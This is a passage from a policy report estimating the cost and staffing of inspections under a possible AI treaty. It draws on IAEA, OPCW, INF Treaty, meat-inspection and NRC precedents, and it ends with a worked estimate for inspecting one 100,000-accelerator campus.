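- **Plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent:** 30 × √E man-days, with a minimum allowance of 1.5 man-years.
- **All other facilities:** one-third of a man-year plus 0.4 × E man-days.

E is the material a plant holds or the material that passes through it in a year, whichever is greater. It is measured in effective kilograms, which count material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram enriched to 4 percent counts as 0.0016 effective kilograms.

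For a reactor, the limit is 50 inspector-days a year (300 ÷ 6). The limit is pooled across a state's reactors and sealed stores, so a state with ten reactors and no sealed stores must accept up to 500 inspector-days a year across all ten.

A plutonium plant with 400 effective kilograms has a limit of 30 × √400 = 600 inspector-days. With four times as much plutonium, the limit only doubles, to 1,200. The minimum allowance of 1.5 man-years, or 450 inspector-days, applies to plants with less than 225 effective kilograms.

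A fuel factory that processes 300,000 kilograms of uranium a year at 4 percent enrichment has an E of 480 effective kilograms, so its limit is 100 + 0.4 × 480 = 292 inspector-days. These formulas apply only above five effective kilograms. Smaller facilities receive at most one routine inspection a year.

Actual effort can be far below the limits. Inspections took an average of 10.5 calendar-days per location in 2023, or about seven inspector-days under the two-thirds assumption, though that average includes many sites much smaller than a reactor. Using the whole allowance for one reactor would cost €850,000 a year, at the full cost of €17,000 per inspector-day.

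The IAEA concentrates on the material and plants that could contribute to a weapon soonest. Its analysts estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to a bomb and sort the routes into three groups: up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. The agency checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. A team for each state then chooses the inspections, combining several tasks in one visit and considering how close the facilities are to each other.

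By mid-2025 the agency had applied a revised version of this method to 45 states. The expected number of yearly field activities stayed the same or fell for almost all of them, and a few needed a limited increase. The agency attributes part of its efficiency to random selection and better technology. An AI inspectorate could also visit the largest training sites often and select the rest at random. In that case, v in the cost equation would be an average of very different visit rates.

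An AI agreement could use H100-equivalents in place of effective kilograms. Under a square-root rule, a campus with one million H100-equivalents would have an inspection limit ten times that of a site with 10,000, although it has a hundred times the capacity. The rule would also favor consolidation, because splitting one site into four equal ones would give each half the original limit and so double the total. That supports the proposals to move chips into fewer buildings, if the work of inspecting a data center grows more slowly than its size.

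### A flat budget and unpaid dues

The IAEA's regular verification budget rose from €162 million in 2023 to €171.4 million in 2026, or about 1.9 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. The agency expects the 2027 budget to differ from the 2026 budget by one euro at constant prices.

The amount of nuclear material under IAEA safeguards has grown faster than the agency's fieldwork. An IAEA summary, apparently for 2018 because its count of activities matches that year's, lists 13,612 days in the field, 1,314 locations and 137 remotely monitored facilities. By 2023, the material under safeguards had grown by 11 percent, field days by 5 percent and the number of remotely monitored facilities by 20 percent. Remote monitoring may have helped limit visits, but its effect cannot be distinguished in these totals from changes in planning or in the kinds of plants inspected.

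The agency's 2026 plan includes €40.2 million of verification work that regular dues do not cover, equal to 23 percent of the regular budget. That sum includes €8.7 million for instruments, €7.8 million for information technology and €3.4 million for laboratories. Training for the national authorities that deal with inspectors has less than €1 million in regular funding and needs another €3.6 million.

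The agency protects ordinary inspections from this shortage. The regular budget pays for them, while improvements depend increasingly on voluntary money and donated services or equipment, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). Twenty-three states and the European Commission run support programs that provide such help. Because some of it arrives as equipment or staff time, the cash figures understate the whole system's cost.

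The agency is also exploring a fund that could accept contributions from private companies. An AI inspectorate with such a fund would have a conflict of interest if the donors included the companies it inspected. Charging every operator a compulsory fee would raise money from the same companies without letting them decide whether to pay.

States can also approve the budget and then fail to pay their share on time. According to AllMind AI's summary of an IAEA report, states owed roughly €135 million in overdue payments in late 2025, and the shortfall could endanger operations and payroll. The figure is second-hand and covers the whole agency. If it is right, the debt equals 31 percent of the agency's 2026 operational budget. An AI inspectorate that relied on yearly dues would need a cash reserve to keep its inspectors traveling when large contributors paid late.

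## Chemical industry inspections: how the OPCW covers thousands of plants with about 200 visits a year

The OPCW has thousands of plants to watch and a verification budget about one-fifth the size of the IAEA's. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans chemical weapons and binds 193 states. Ordinary chemical plants could make such weapons or their ingredients, so the treaty opens many of them to inspectors. The OPCW made 200 industry inspections in both 2024 and 2025. It visits the most dangerous plants often and inspects only a small sample of the rest. An AI inspectorate with hundreds or thousands of declared sites would probably have to do something similar.

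### How the Convention ranks plants

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, ordered roughly by how much industry uses them and how relevant they are to chemical warfare (UK government, 2016). Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no civilian use, such as the nerve agent VX and the toxin ricin. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in bulk.

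The largest category is "other chemical production facilities". These plants make organic chemicals that are on none of the three lists, but some have equipment that could make listed chemicals.

How the OPCW selects sites depends on their category. The Convention requires "systematic verification" of Schedule 1 facilities through visits and instruments left on site, with the frequency of visits based on risk. Each Schedule 2 plant above a certain size gets an initial inspection, in which inspectors assess how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and how easily it could switch to making weapons. These assessments guide the number and length of later visits. The OPCW picks Schedule 3 and other plants at random. For the other plants, it weights the draw by geography, what it knows about each plant and proposals from member states.

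### Limits on each visit

| Category | Yearly output that makes a plant inspectable | Minimum notice | Maximum time on site | Maximum visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Small amounts; laboratories making under 100 grams are exempt | 24 hours | Depends on the site's agreement | Depends on risk |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 |
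| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |
| Other plants | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 |

The Schedule 2 threshold also counts chemicals that a plant processes or consumes. The OPCW and the inspected state can agree to extend inspections beyond the 24-hour and 96-hour limits. Under American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the 24-hour notice period for a routine Schedule 1 inspection ends when the team arrives at the port or airport. For the other categories, the notice period ends when the team arrives at the plant.

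Companies must declare some plants that are too small to inspect. For example, they must declare a plant that makes 50 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, but inspectors can visit only plants that make more than 200 tonnes. An AI agreement could likewise require declarations for data centers with at least 5,000 H100-equivalents and inspections for those with at least 10,000. Other states would then know about the smaller data centers without paying for regular visits to them.

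*Verification*, by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), describes how a visit proceeds. The authority acknowledges the OPCW's notice within an hour, tells the plant who is coming, and sends escort officers ahead to help it prepare. The visit opens with a briefing and site tour of at most three hours. Inspectors then check whether the quantities in the production, sales and purchase records add up. Before leaving, they write a preliminary report, which company and government staff review. Time spent writing the report doesn't count toward the 24-hour and 96-hour limits, so inspectors may stay longer than those limits.

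At the other chemical plants, inspectors have fewer rights than at Schedule 2 plants. They may see records only if they and the host state agree that this would help, and managed access applies even to the plants that are the focus of the visit. Data center inspectors who had equally short visits but a broader mandate might not finish their work. They might be able to check the serial numbers of a sample of chips in 24 hours, but they probably could not read training code under negotiated access in that time.

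### The yearly cap for each state

The Convention also caps the combined number of inspections at Schedule 3 and other plants in each state. The formula, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, is:

**maximum inspections a year = the lower of 3 + 5% of declared plants, or 20**

A state with 100 declared plants must accept up to 3 + 5 = 8 inspections a year. A state with 1,000 plants would have to accept up to 3 + 50 = 53, but the limit is 20 a year.

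| Declared Schedule 3 and other plants | 3 + 5% | Cap | Largest share visited in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% |

In the state with 1,000 plants, the average plant would wait at least 50 years between visits. Under the cap, states with large chemical industries avoid most of the inspections they would otherwise receive, even though they have the most places to hide something.

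India's combined total of inspections at Schedule 3 and other plants reached the cap of 20 in 2014 and 2017 and has never exceeded it. India received 25 industry inspections in 2014, but the five at Schedule 2 plants did not count toward the cap. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) also gives 20 as the maximum for the United States. The formula gives 20 only for countries with 340 or more plants, so both countries must have had at least that many.

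If an AI treaty used this formula, the country where inspections matter most would have the smallest share of its sites inspected. If the United States had half of the roughly 430 data centers above 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would declare 215 sites and have to accept at most 13 inspections a year, enough to cover 6 percent of them. If the cap covered every site, inspectors might not visit the largest training campuses for years. The chemical treaty avoids this problem by exempting Schedule 1 and 2 facilities from the cap.

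### Visits and coverage rates

The OPCW (2025) gives the number of inspections in 2024 and the inspector-days they took in its report on that year. The 2025 numbers come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). In the table below, these figures are measured values, but the numbers of inspectable sites are assumptions that add up to 5,000. The coverage rates are only as accurate as that guess.

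| Category | Visits, 2024 | Visits, 2025 | Inspector-days per visit, 2024 | Inspectable sites (assumed) | Coverage rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 11 | 20.8 | 25 | 44% |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 49 | 18.0 | 200 | 25% |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 375 | 2.7% |
| Other plants | 137 | 130 | 8.3 | 4,400 | 3.0% |
| All | 200 | 200 | 11.1 | 5,000 | 4% |

About 200 visits a year would cover 5 percent of sites if the total were 4,000, and 3.3 percent if it were 6,000. On average, a Schedule 2 plant is visited about every four years, and a plant in the last category about every 34 years. That gap is wide enough that fairly large errors in the assumed numbers would not eliminate it.

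The OPCW also spends more inspector time per visit at the plants it visits often. In 2024, Schedule 1 and 2 sites received 27 percent of the visits but 44 percent of the 2,223 inspector-days. The OPCW did not visit any plant twice that year.

The 2025 visits took place in 39 states. For 2023, 88 states declared facilities or activities to the OPCW, 20 of them late (OPCW, 2025). If an AI inspectorate based its yearly plan on declarations, late ones would mean it was using an outdated list.

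The inspector-day figures can replace the invented value of d in the cost equation. A short check of one plant takes about eight inspector-days, and a risk-based visit takes 18 to 21. The example of 20 inspector-days per visit was therefore close to the OPCW's figure for its most sensitive industrial sites. A large AI campus might take longer, depending on its size and the inspectors' tasks, but we can't tell from the chemical data.

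### Inspectors and how they spend their time

We have to infer team size from these averages. A Schedule 2 visit lasting the full 96 hours would need four or five inspectors to reach 18 inspector-days. The average of 8.3 inspector-days at other plants fits four inspectors for about two days or three for nearly three days, if the OPCW counts the briefing and report writing as part of the visit.

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University analysis of arms control data. The 2024 total of 3,530 inspector-days, which includes work on old and abandoned chemical weapons, comes to about 35 days per inspector. IAEA inspectors also average about 35, if they have access to a facility on two-thirds of their days away. The two agencies may count days differently, so the match could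 be a coincidence. Still, both figures are less than half the 80 days a year assumed for the hypothetical AI inspectorate.

Training takes up some of the missing time. Between the OPCW council's meetings in October 2025 and March 2026, inspectors spent 984 days on courses. At that rate, a full year would total about 2,400 days, more than inspectors spent at chemical plants in all of 2024, though the rate may be unusually high in winter. An AI inspectorate would also need plenty of training, because its inspectors would have to keep up with new chips and network equipment.

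The OPCW also normally limits its inspectors to seven years of service. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that this limit already drives experienced people out. With 100 inspectors, the OPCW must replace at least 14 a year on average. Regular turnover makes it harder for inspectors to grow too close to the companies they visit, but the agency must keep paying to recruit and train replacements.

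Hiring might be harder for an AI inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior machine learning engineers at the leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. At 35 days on site a year, an inspector earning $130,000 costs about $3,700 in pay per day on site, and an engineer earning $500,000 costs about $14,300. Technicians can read serial numbers and check seals, so only inspections of code or network settings would need such an engineer.

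Emergencies also compete with routine visits for inspectors' time. The OPCW received no request for a challenge inspection in 2024, yet non-routine missions took 820 inspector-days, more than all 42 Schedule 2 inspections combined. An inspectorate staffed only for its routine schedule would have to cancel visits whenever a crisis came up.

### Average and marginal cost

In November 2025, member states approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027. The decision, from the OPCW (2025), assigns these amounts to verification:

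| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification chapter | €33.2 million | €34.2 million |
| Industry inspections | 210 | 241 |
| Average per industry inspection | €158,000 | €142,000 |

The averages are upper bounds on what the verification chapter spends per industry inspection, because the chapter also pays for work on old weapons and for other missions. Dividing the chapter's spending by inspector-days gives a fairer estimate of the cost per inspection. If each industry inspection takes 11.1 inspector-days in 2026 and the other work stays at its 2024 level of 1,307 inspector-days, the total is about 3,640. Each inspector-day then costs €9,100, a little over half of the IAEA's figure, and an average industry inspection costs about €100,000.

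Even the larger averages leave out €47.5 million of the 2026 budget, which pays for administration, international cooperation and other costs, including some support for the inspectors. Dividing the OPCW's whole budget by 210 gives €395,000 per inspection, which is far too high because the agency does much more than visit factories. A new AI agency would still have to pay for its own offices, lawyers and security, so €100,000 is too low for the full average cost of a visit.

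Between the two years, the verification chapter grows by €963,000 and the number of inspections grows by 31. This gives a crude marginal cost of about €31,000 per additional inspection, a fifth of the 2026 average.

This figure may be too high or too low, because other spending in the chapter changes between the years along with the number of visits. If pay and prices rise by 2 percent, they account for €665,000 of the increase, which leaves only €9,600 per additional inspection. If the OPCW instead moves €1 million from other verification work to industry inspections, the true figure is about €63,000.

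Salaries provide another check on the figure of €31,000 per additional inspection. The 31 additional inspections take about 345 inspector-days, as many as ten inspectors deliver in a year. Hiring ten would cost $0.8 million to $1.3 million in pay, roughly the entire increase, before travel. So €31,000 is believable if the present inspectors can do some of the extra work, but a new AI agency would have no spare inspectors to draw on, and a large expansion would probably cost more per visit.

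An inspectorate can lower the cost of each additional inspection by sending a team to two plants on one trip. Suppose four inspectors spend two days at each plant and one day traveling in each direction. Two separate trips take 32 working days and eight return fares. A combined trip, with a day to move between the plants, takes 28 working days and four return fares. That saves an eighth of the time and half the long-distance fares. But the choice of the second plant is no longer fully random, and operators near the first plant may guess that they are next.

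### The dispute over 210 or 241 inspections

The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The 210 approved for 2026 are more than in 2024 or 2025, but fewer than before the pandemic. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, the Indian delegation objected that 241 inspections would fit within a budget with zero nominal growth (no increase, even for inflation) and that member states had decided in favor of 241 in 2023. It suggested covering any shortfall in 2027 with money left over from 2024. In a later statement, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, it asked for savings in administration.

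India had a reasonable case, provided that enough inspectors were available. At the marginal cost of €31,000 each, another 31 inspections in 2026 would have cost about €1 million, or 1.2 percent of the total budget. They would have cost €4.9 million, or 6 percent, at the average of €158,000, but the marginal cost is the right one for a change this small.

The UK government also welcomed the planned increase, in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. It repeated its support for 241 inspections in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

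The OPCW's Director-General told the council in March 2026 that even the 210 inspections might not be feasible, because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several states. The agency had completed 45 of them by then, slightly ahead of an even pace. Thirty-two states were also behind on their payments in November 2025, and the OPCW had to draw €3 million from its reserve that year.

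The plan for 2027 was preliminary when states approved it, and the 241 inspections and €34.2 million may both have changed since. The OPCW's council took a decision on a new draft budget for that year on October 7, 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

### Whether low coverage deters cheating

With 5,000 inspectable plants, 210 inspections a year give a coverage rate of 4.2 percent, and 241 give 4.8 percent. Neither rate would worry an operator who planned to break the rules once, at one ordinary plant. If a plant has a 3 percent chance of a visit each year and inspectors would notice the violation half of the time, the yearly risk of being caught is 1.5 percent. A purely calculating operator would then be deterred only if the penalty were at least about 66 times the gain.

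Inspectors are much more likely to visit a cheater who uses many plants or carries on for years. Even in a state with 1,000 plants, where each plant has at most a 2 percent chance of a visit in a given year, a program spread over ten plants for five years has up to a 64 percent chance of at least one visit. This assumes that inspectors choose plants independently each year and that the state can't steer them away. Sampling at these rates therefore works best against large, lasting programs, which in chemistry are also the most dangerous.

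Forbidden AI training would be harder to catch this way. A single campus could complete a large training run within months, so there might be only one site to find and less than a year to find it. A 4 percent coverage rate would be far too low for the largest campuses, but it might be acceptable for small sites that could train a dangerous model only by working together for a long time.

Advance notice of inspections weakens deterrence further. An AI operator with five days' warning could stop a forbidden run and delete the files, although moving thousands of accelerators out of the building would be much harder to hide. The 24 hours' notice used for Schedule 1 facilities would give operators less time to hide violations, but it would also give hosts less time to protect their secrets.

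Visiting more declared factories would also do little to detect cheating elsewhere, such as at undeclared military sites. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 locations there may have been connected with the former government's chemical weapons program. It is still trying to resolve 19 of the 26 gaps it found in Syria's declarations. The agency has relied on interviews, documents, samples and special missions for this work, which isn't included in the cost of a routine inspection.

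## Inspectors who never leave: missile plants, slaughterhouses and a draft AI agreement

An operator who expects one visit every few years can plan a forbidden training run between visits. Stationing inspectors permanently at a data center eliminates those unmonitored periods, but it takes more labor than any other inspection design. Two American agencies already keep inspectors at private plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union once kept them at each other's missile factories. Staffing across these programs has ranged from about one to thirty people per site.

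### How many people one post takes

A post is a position that one inspector fills at a time. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works roughly 1,700 of them, so filling a post day and night takes 8,760 ÷ 1,700 = 5.2 people. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), puts direct work at 1,481 hours per employee a year, leaving out training and general office tasks as well as leave. At that figure, the post takes 5.9 people. A fair estimate is therefore five to six people for a post filled day and night, and 1.2 to 1.4 for one filled eight hours a day on 250 working days a year.

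A post staffed around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 1,095 inspector-days a year. Two such posts would take almost as many as the 2,223 the OPCW spent on all 200 of its industry inspections in 2024.

### The missile plants at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

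The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated what the United States paid at both places. The amounts are in 1990 dollars, and American consumer prices are now about two and a half times as high.

| | Votkinsk (Americans inspecting) | Magna (Americans hosting) |
|---|---|---|
| American staff per three-week rotation | 30 | 50–60 |
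| Setting up the site | $45–50 million | $105–110 million |
| Yearly cost | $10–20 million | $20–30 million |

The United States paid more to host Soviet inspectors than to send its own. Escorts had to accompany the inspectors whenever they left their barracks, and the site always needed translators and sometimes guards. Protecting nearby communications from eavesdropping reportedly cost about $100 million, apparently most of the set-up cost at Magna. The American X-ray machine at Votkinsk cost roughly $40 million, including its development. The Soviets inspected missiles by eye and flew many of their inspectors on Aeroflot, their commercial airline, so some of the American expense was a choice.

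The staff costs at Votkinsk can be recalculated from the Congressional Budget Office's assumptions. It assumed $500 a day for each contractor and two days of pay for every day at the site, to cover preparation, debriefing and rest. A 21-day rotation therefore meant 42 days of pay for each of 30 people, or 30 × 42 × $500 = $630,000. Adding flights and multiplying by about 15 rotations a year gives $10 million to $12 million, the low end of the yearly range.

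Two days of pay for each day on site also means the United States employed about 60 people to keep 30 at Votkinsk. If those 30 worked in three shifts, at most ten were on duty at once, which works out to about six employees per post. This is close to the number calculated from the hours in a year.

During the INF Treaty's first three years, each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at the other's declared sites. The American inspections at Soviet bases cost $1 million to $2 million a year in total, about a tenth of the cost of keeping inspectors permanently at the one factory.

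Inspectors at Votkinsk could not enter the factory, but they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them. That was enough because any finished missile had to leave by road or rail. Inspectors at the gate of a data center could likewise see whether accelerators come or go, which would keep the chip registry accurate. But they would learn nothing about what the chips were calculating, and they would not see a trained model being sent out over a network cable.

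Negotiators of a later treaty on conventional forces in Europe apparently rejected this kind of monitoring. Many European states thought it unfair that inspectors would see their arms factories but not those in the United States and Canada, which lay outside the treaty's zone. An AI agreement would reverse the imbalance, since most large data centers are American.

### Slaughterhouses

American meat companies may not slaughter animals unless inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) are on site. According to Department of Agriculture (USDA) budget notes, FSIS covered about 7,100 plants in fiscal 2025 with the equivalent of 8,084 full-time employees. Of these, 7,283 worked in the field, or about one per plant. FSIS spent $1.07 billion of its $1.21 billion appropriation on inspecting these plants, and had another $230 million of non-federal money for meat, poultry and egg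 inspection. The inspection spending and the non-federal money together come to about $184,000 per plant.

Staffing at individual plants often differs greatly from the average. Most plants are small or very small, according to FSIS (2026), and one inspector can cover several of them in a day if they only process meat. A large slaughterhouse needs a team on every shift.

The public pays for inspectors' ordinary working day. Plants reimburse the government for overtime and holiday inspection beyond the mandatory eight-hour shift, according to OpenOMB's *Salaries and Expenses and 1 other account*. Data centers run around the clock, so if the public paid for one eight-hour shift on 250 working days, it would cover 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, and the operator would pay for the other 77 percent.

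Meat inspectors are also fairly cheap to employ. Pay and benefits at FSIS averaged about $123,000 per employee in 2025. Plant inspectors hold grades 5 to 9 on the federal 15-grade pay scale and learn the job through a classroom course and mentoring, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026). People with similar training could do the simpler checks at a data center, but not review code.

When plants cannot legally operate without an inspector, the inspectorate cannot control its workload. Twenty-nine American states run their own meat inspection programs with partial federal funding. USDA warns that if the states ended these programs, FSIS would be legally required to inspect about 2,000 more plants without the staff or money to do so. An AI inspectorate with the same duty would need spare inspectors before each new data center opened, or the owner's chips would sit idle.

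### Nuclear plants that pay for their own inspectors

The NRC places two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant, according to Scher and colleagues. Apart from certain excluded activities, the law requires it to recover almost its entire budget from the companies it regulates. For fiscal 2026, the annual fee for each of the 95 operating reactors is $5.55 million, or $5.88 million with the charge for spent fuel and decommissioning.

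The NRC charges for inspections separately from the annual fee, at $337 an hour. The annual fee covers costs it can't bill to a particular company, such as research and computer systems. Two resident inspectors who each did 1,481 hours of direct work would cost about $1 million a year at the hourly rate. Even if their shifts never overlapped, they would be on duty for only 2,962 hours, about a third of the year, so nuclear plants with permanently stationed inspectors are not watched around the clock.

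At $337 an hour, an eight-hour inspector-day costs about $2,700, compared with the IAEA's full cost of a little over $18,000. The two agencies' budgets cover different work, but much of the gap arises because resident inspectors spend most of their working year at the plant and don't fly to it. Permanent presence is still expensive per site because it uses so many days.

More than half of the NRC's $337 hourly rate pays for support. The NRC charges companies applying to build advanced reactors a reduced rate of $154, which covers only the salaries and benefits of its reactor safety staff. The full rate rose from $318 in 2025, mainly because the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer employees doing direct work, while its support costs hardly fell. An AI inspectorate's hourly cost could rise in the same way if it lost inspectors.

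When operators share a fixed cost, each one's fee falls as the number of sites grows. The NRC divides a fixed $527.6 million equally among the reactors. When the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status, the number of reactors rose from 94 to 95, which made each one's fee about $60,000 lower than it would otherwise have been. Data centers could share the fixed costs of an inspectorate in the same way, but they vary far more in size than reactors do. The reactors' fee of $5.55 million would be minor for a gigawatt campus but far too high for a university with three servers. A fee per H100-equivalent would avoid this problem.

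### What Article VII requires

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 goes further than resident inspection. Article VII commits states to "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every declared cluster above the 16-chip limit. The treaty's technical body would choose the methods, which may include:

- inspectors at the site
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power use, heat and network traffic
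- mechanisms on the chips, including remote shutdown
- operators' declarations of what the chips are running, with reruns to check them

The draft therefore does not require a person at every site around the clock. But Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that a chip's owner could exploit. Until the technology improves, they expect that states will need to either monitor chips continuously on site or keep them switched off.

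Under Article VII, if the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator must power down the chips, and inspectors or other approved means must keep confirming that they stay off. This should take fewer people than monitoring a working site, since a power meter and a sealed switch can do much of the checking. But the operator would lose the use of the chips, so it would have good reason to pay for more inspectors if that would keep the site running.

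The technical body could also slow the connections between chips to hinder large training runs. Inspectors would then spend more time on network equipment and less on reading code.

Another article also requires specialist inspectors representing both the United States and China to be physically present before any training run of more than 10²² operations and to approve it in writing, after checking that the code uses only permitted techniques. They could travel in for each run, so this does not require two permanent posts. Broken chips would create steadier work. The draft counts a failed chip as a working one until someone certifies its destruction, which resident inspectors could witness without a special trip.

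### Staff for one data center

| Arrangement | People per site | Yearly cost per site | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average meat plant | 1 | $184,000 | Measured, but mostly small plants |
| Two residents, as at a nuclear plant | 2 | $1 million | Borrowed: Nuclear Regulatory Commission hours and rate |
| One post, day and night | 5–6 | $3 million | Calculated from the same rate |
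| One American and one Chinese inspector always on duty | 10–12 | $5.9 million | Same, doubled |
| Gate watch, as at Votkinsk | 30 on site, about 60 employed | $25–50 million | Congressional Budget Office estimate at today's prices |

These costs leave out the host's staff, and only the Votkinsk row includes international travel. A campus with several gates would need more posts.

Two or three resident inspectors working in the daytime seem to be enough for most data centers, provided that cameras, seals and power meters keep a record overnight. A night watch adds little to that record, because a person looking at a rack can't tell whether it is training a new model or answering questions with an old one. The case for a joint watch of 10 to 12 people is strongest at the few campuses that could finish a forbidden training run within weeks, where each side would want its own inspector present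 if an alarm went off.

### Whether precedent makes this affordable

Scher and colleagues cite meat plants and nuclear plants as precedents for continuous government monitoring of private businesses. Similar monitoring would be affordable at AI data centers, at least large ones. A data center with 10,000 H100s held about $310 million worth of chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. A permanent inspection post costing $3 million a year would add about 1 percent of that annually, or 0.1 percent at a site with 100,000 chips. At a cluster barely above the 16-chip limit, the post's annual cost would be about six times the value of the chips. Permanent inspectors therefore make financial sense only if states first move small clusters into larger buildings, as the draft agreement proposes.

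Both domestic cases rest on one country's law and on inspectors who live nearby, so they may not carry over to an international agreement. Meat inspectors also earn modest salaries, and people able to read training code would cost more. If all six people in a round-the-clock post were engineers on $500,000 a year, their pay alone would reach $3 million. But living abroad did not make each inspector at Votkinsk especially expensive. Staff there cost about $1,000 per inspector-day in 1990, or $2,500 at today's prices, which is slightly less than the NRC's rate with its overhead. Votkinsk cost so much because the United States kept thirty people there, while a nuclear plant has two.

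The legal point is harder to answer. An NRC inspector works under the same government as the plant, and the owner can take a dispute to court. The inspector needs no interpreter, and the state has little reason to suspect the inspector of spying. At Magna, where those conditions were missing, the host needed 50 to 60 people per rotation. Each side had only one such site under the INF Treaty. The Congressional Budget Office expected the next nuclear arms treaty to add four or five in each country. It estimated that monitoring the Soviet sites would cost the United States $25 million to $75 million a year, or $5 million to $19 million per site. Permanent joint monitoring of the roughly 70 data centers above 100 megawatts would take 700 to 840 people, about as many as the IAEA's entire safeguards staff.

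National regulators could supply the resident inspectors at lower cost, with foreign inspectors visiting occasionally to check their work. Article VII could allow a similar arrangement, because it permits more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites. But the savings would be largest in the United States and China, the two countries least likely to trust each other's regulators.

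## One visit to one large AI campus: people, days, equipment and travel

A routine visit to a campus with 100,000 AI accelerators would take a team of six about four days. It would cost about $114,000, not counting headquarters costs or the cameras and meters that stay at the site. Staffing one inspection post around the clock for a year would cost as much as about 26 such visits.

No AI inspectorate has timed these tasks or bought this equipment, so most of the times and prices below are assumptions. Under other reasonable assumptions, the visit could take anywhere from 8 to 108 inspector-days. Most of that range comes from varying the smallest number of missing chips that inspectors must be able to detect.

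### A campus with 1,390 racks

The example campus has 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72, which makes about 1,390 racks. At roughly 200 H100-equivalents per rack, the campus has about 278,000 H100-equivalents. At the average efficiency of the sites on Epoch AI's list, its computers would need about 265 megawatts, which would make it roughly the fourteenth-largest site on that list. The racks would fill two or three buildings the size of those at Abilene, and the estimate assumes three.

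### What the inspectors do

The times below are for a repeat visit. By then the inspectorate has the floor plans, its cameras are running, and it has a registry of every accelerator's identification number and rack position.

| Task | Inspectors | Hours each | Total hours | Reason for the time and team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting | 6 | 2 | 12 | Everyone needs the safety briefing; the OPCW allows up to three hours for briefing and tour |
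| Floor-plan check | 2 | 8 | 16 | A little under three hours per building, in a pair so that one can measure and one can mark the plan |
| Rack count | 2 | 12 | 24 | 30 seconds per rack; one counts and one records |
| Watching exits | 2 | 12 | 24 | Two exits per building, for as long as the count lasts |
| Sample of accelerators | 4 | 12.5 | 50 | 299 checks of ten minutes |
| Records | 2 | 8 | 16 | One day for deliveries, repairs, disposals and power use |
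| Seals and cameras | 2 | 8 | 16 | 60 cameras at ten minutes, 120 seals at three minutes |
| Closing report | 6 | 3 | 18 | Everyone writes up their own findings, and the host reviews the draft |

The tasks add up to 176 hours, or 22 inspector-days of eight hours. Six inspectors staying four days provide 24 inspector-days, which leaves two for following up discrepancies. The total is comparable to existing practice, since the OPCW spends 18 to 21 inspector-days on a visit to one of its most closely watched plants.

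*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines several of these tasks, which it adapts from nuclear inspections. Inspectors check the floor plan to find secret rooms, as well as chips in rooms that the operator has declared as storage or offices. They count the racks to find extra ones standing in plain sight, which a sample drawn from the registry would miss because they aren't listed there. Baker would also have inspectors watch the exits, since an operator could move undeclared racks out of a building before the count reaches them.

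Hosts may want to hide some of what inspectors walk past. Under New START, a US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, the host put soft covers over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. An operator could cover network cabling in the same way, which would add little time if the covers were in place before the count started.

The records check deals with cases where an inspector asks for a missing accelerator and the operator claims to have shipped it elsewhere last week. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each accelerator for a minimum period before sending it on, so that inspectors have a fair chance of seeing it.

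Scher and Thiergart would also compare the site's measured power use with what the declared chips should draw. This comparison could expose a hidden hall, but it would probably miss 1,000 extra accelerators on this campus. They would add only 1 percent to the load, which changes by more than that as computing jobs start and stop. A mix of older and newer chips makes the comparison even harder.

### How many accelerators to check

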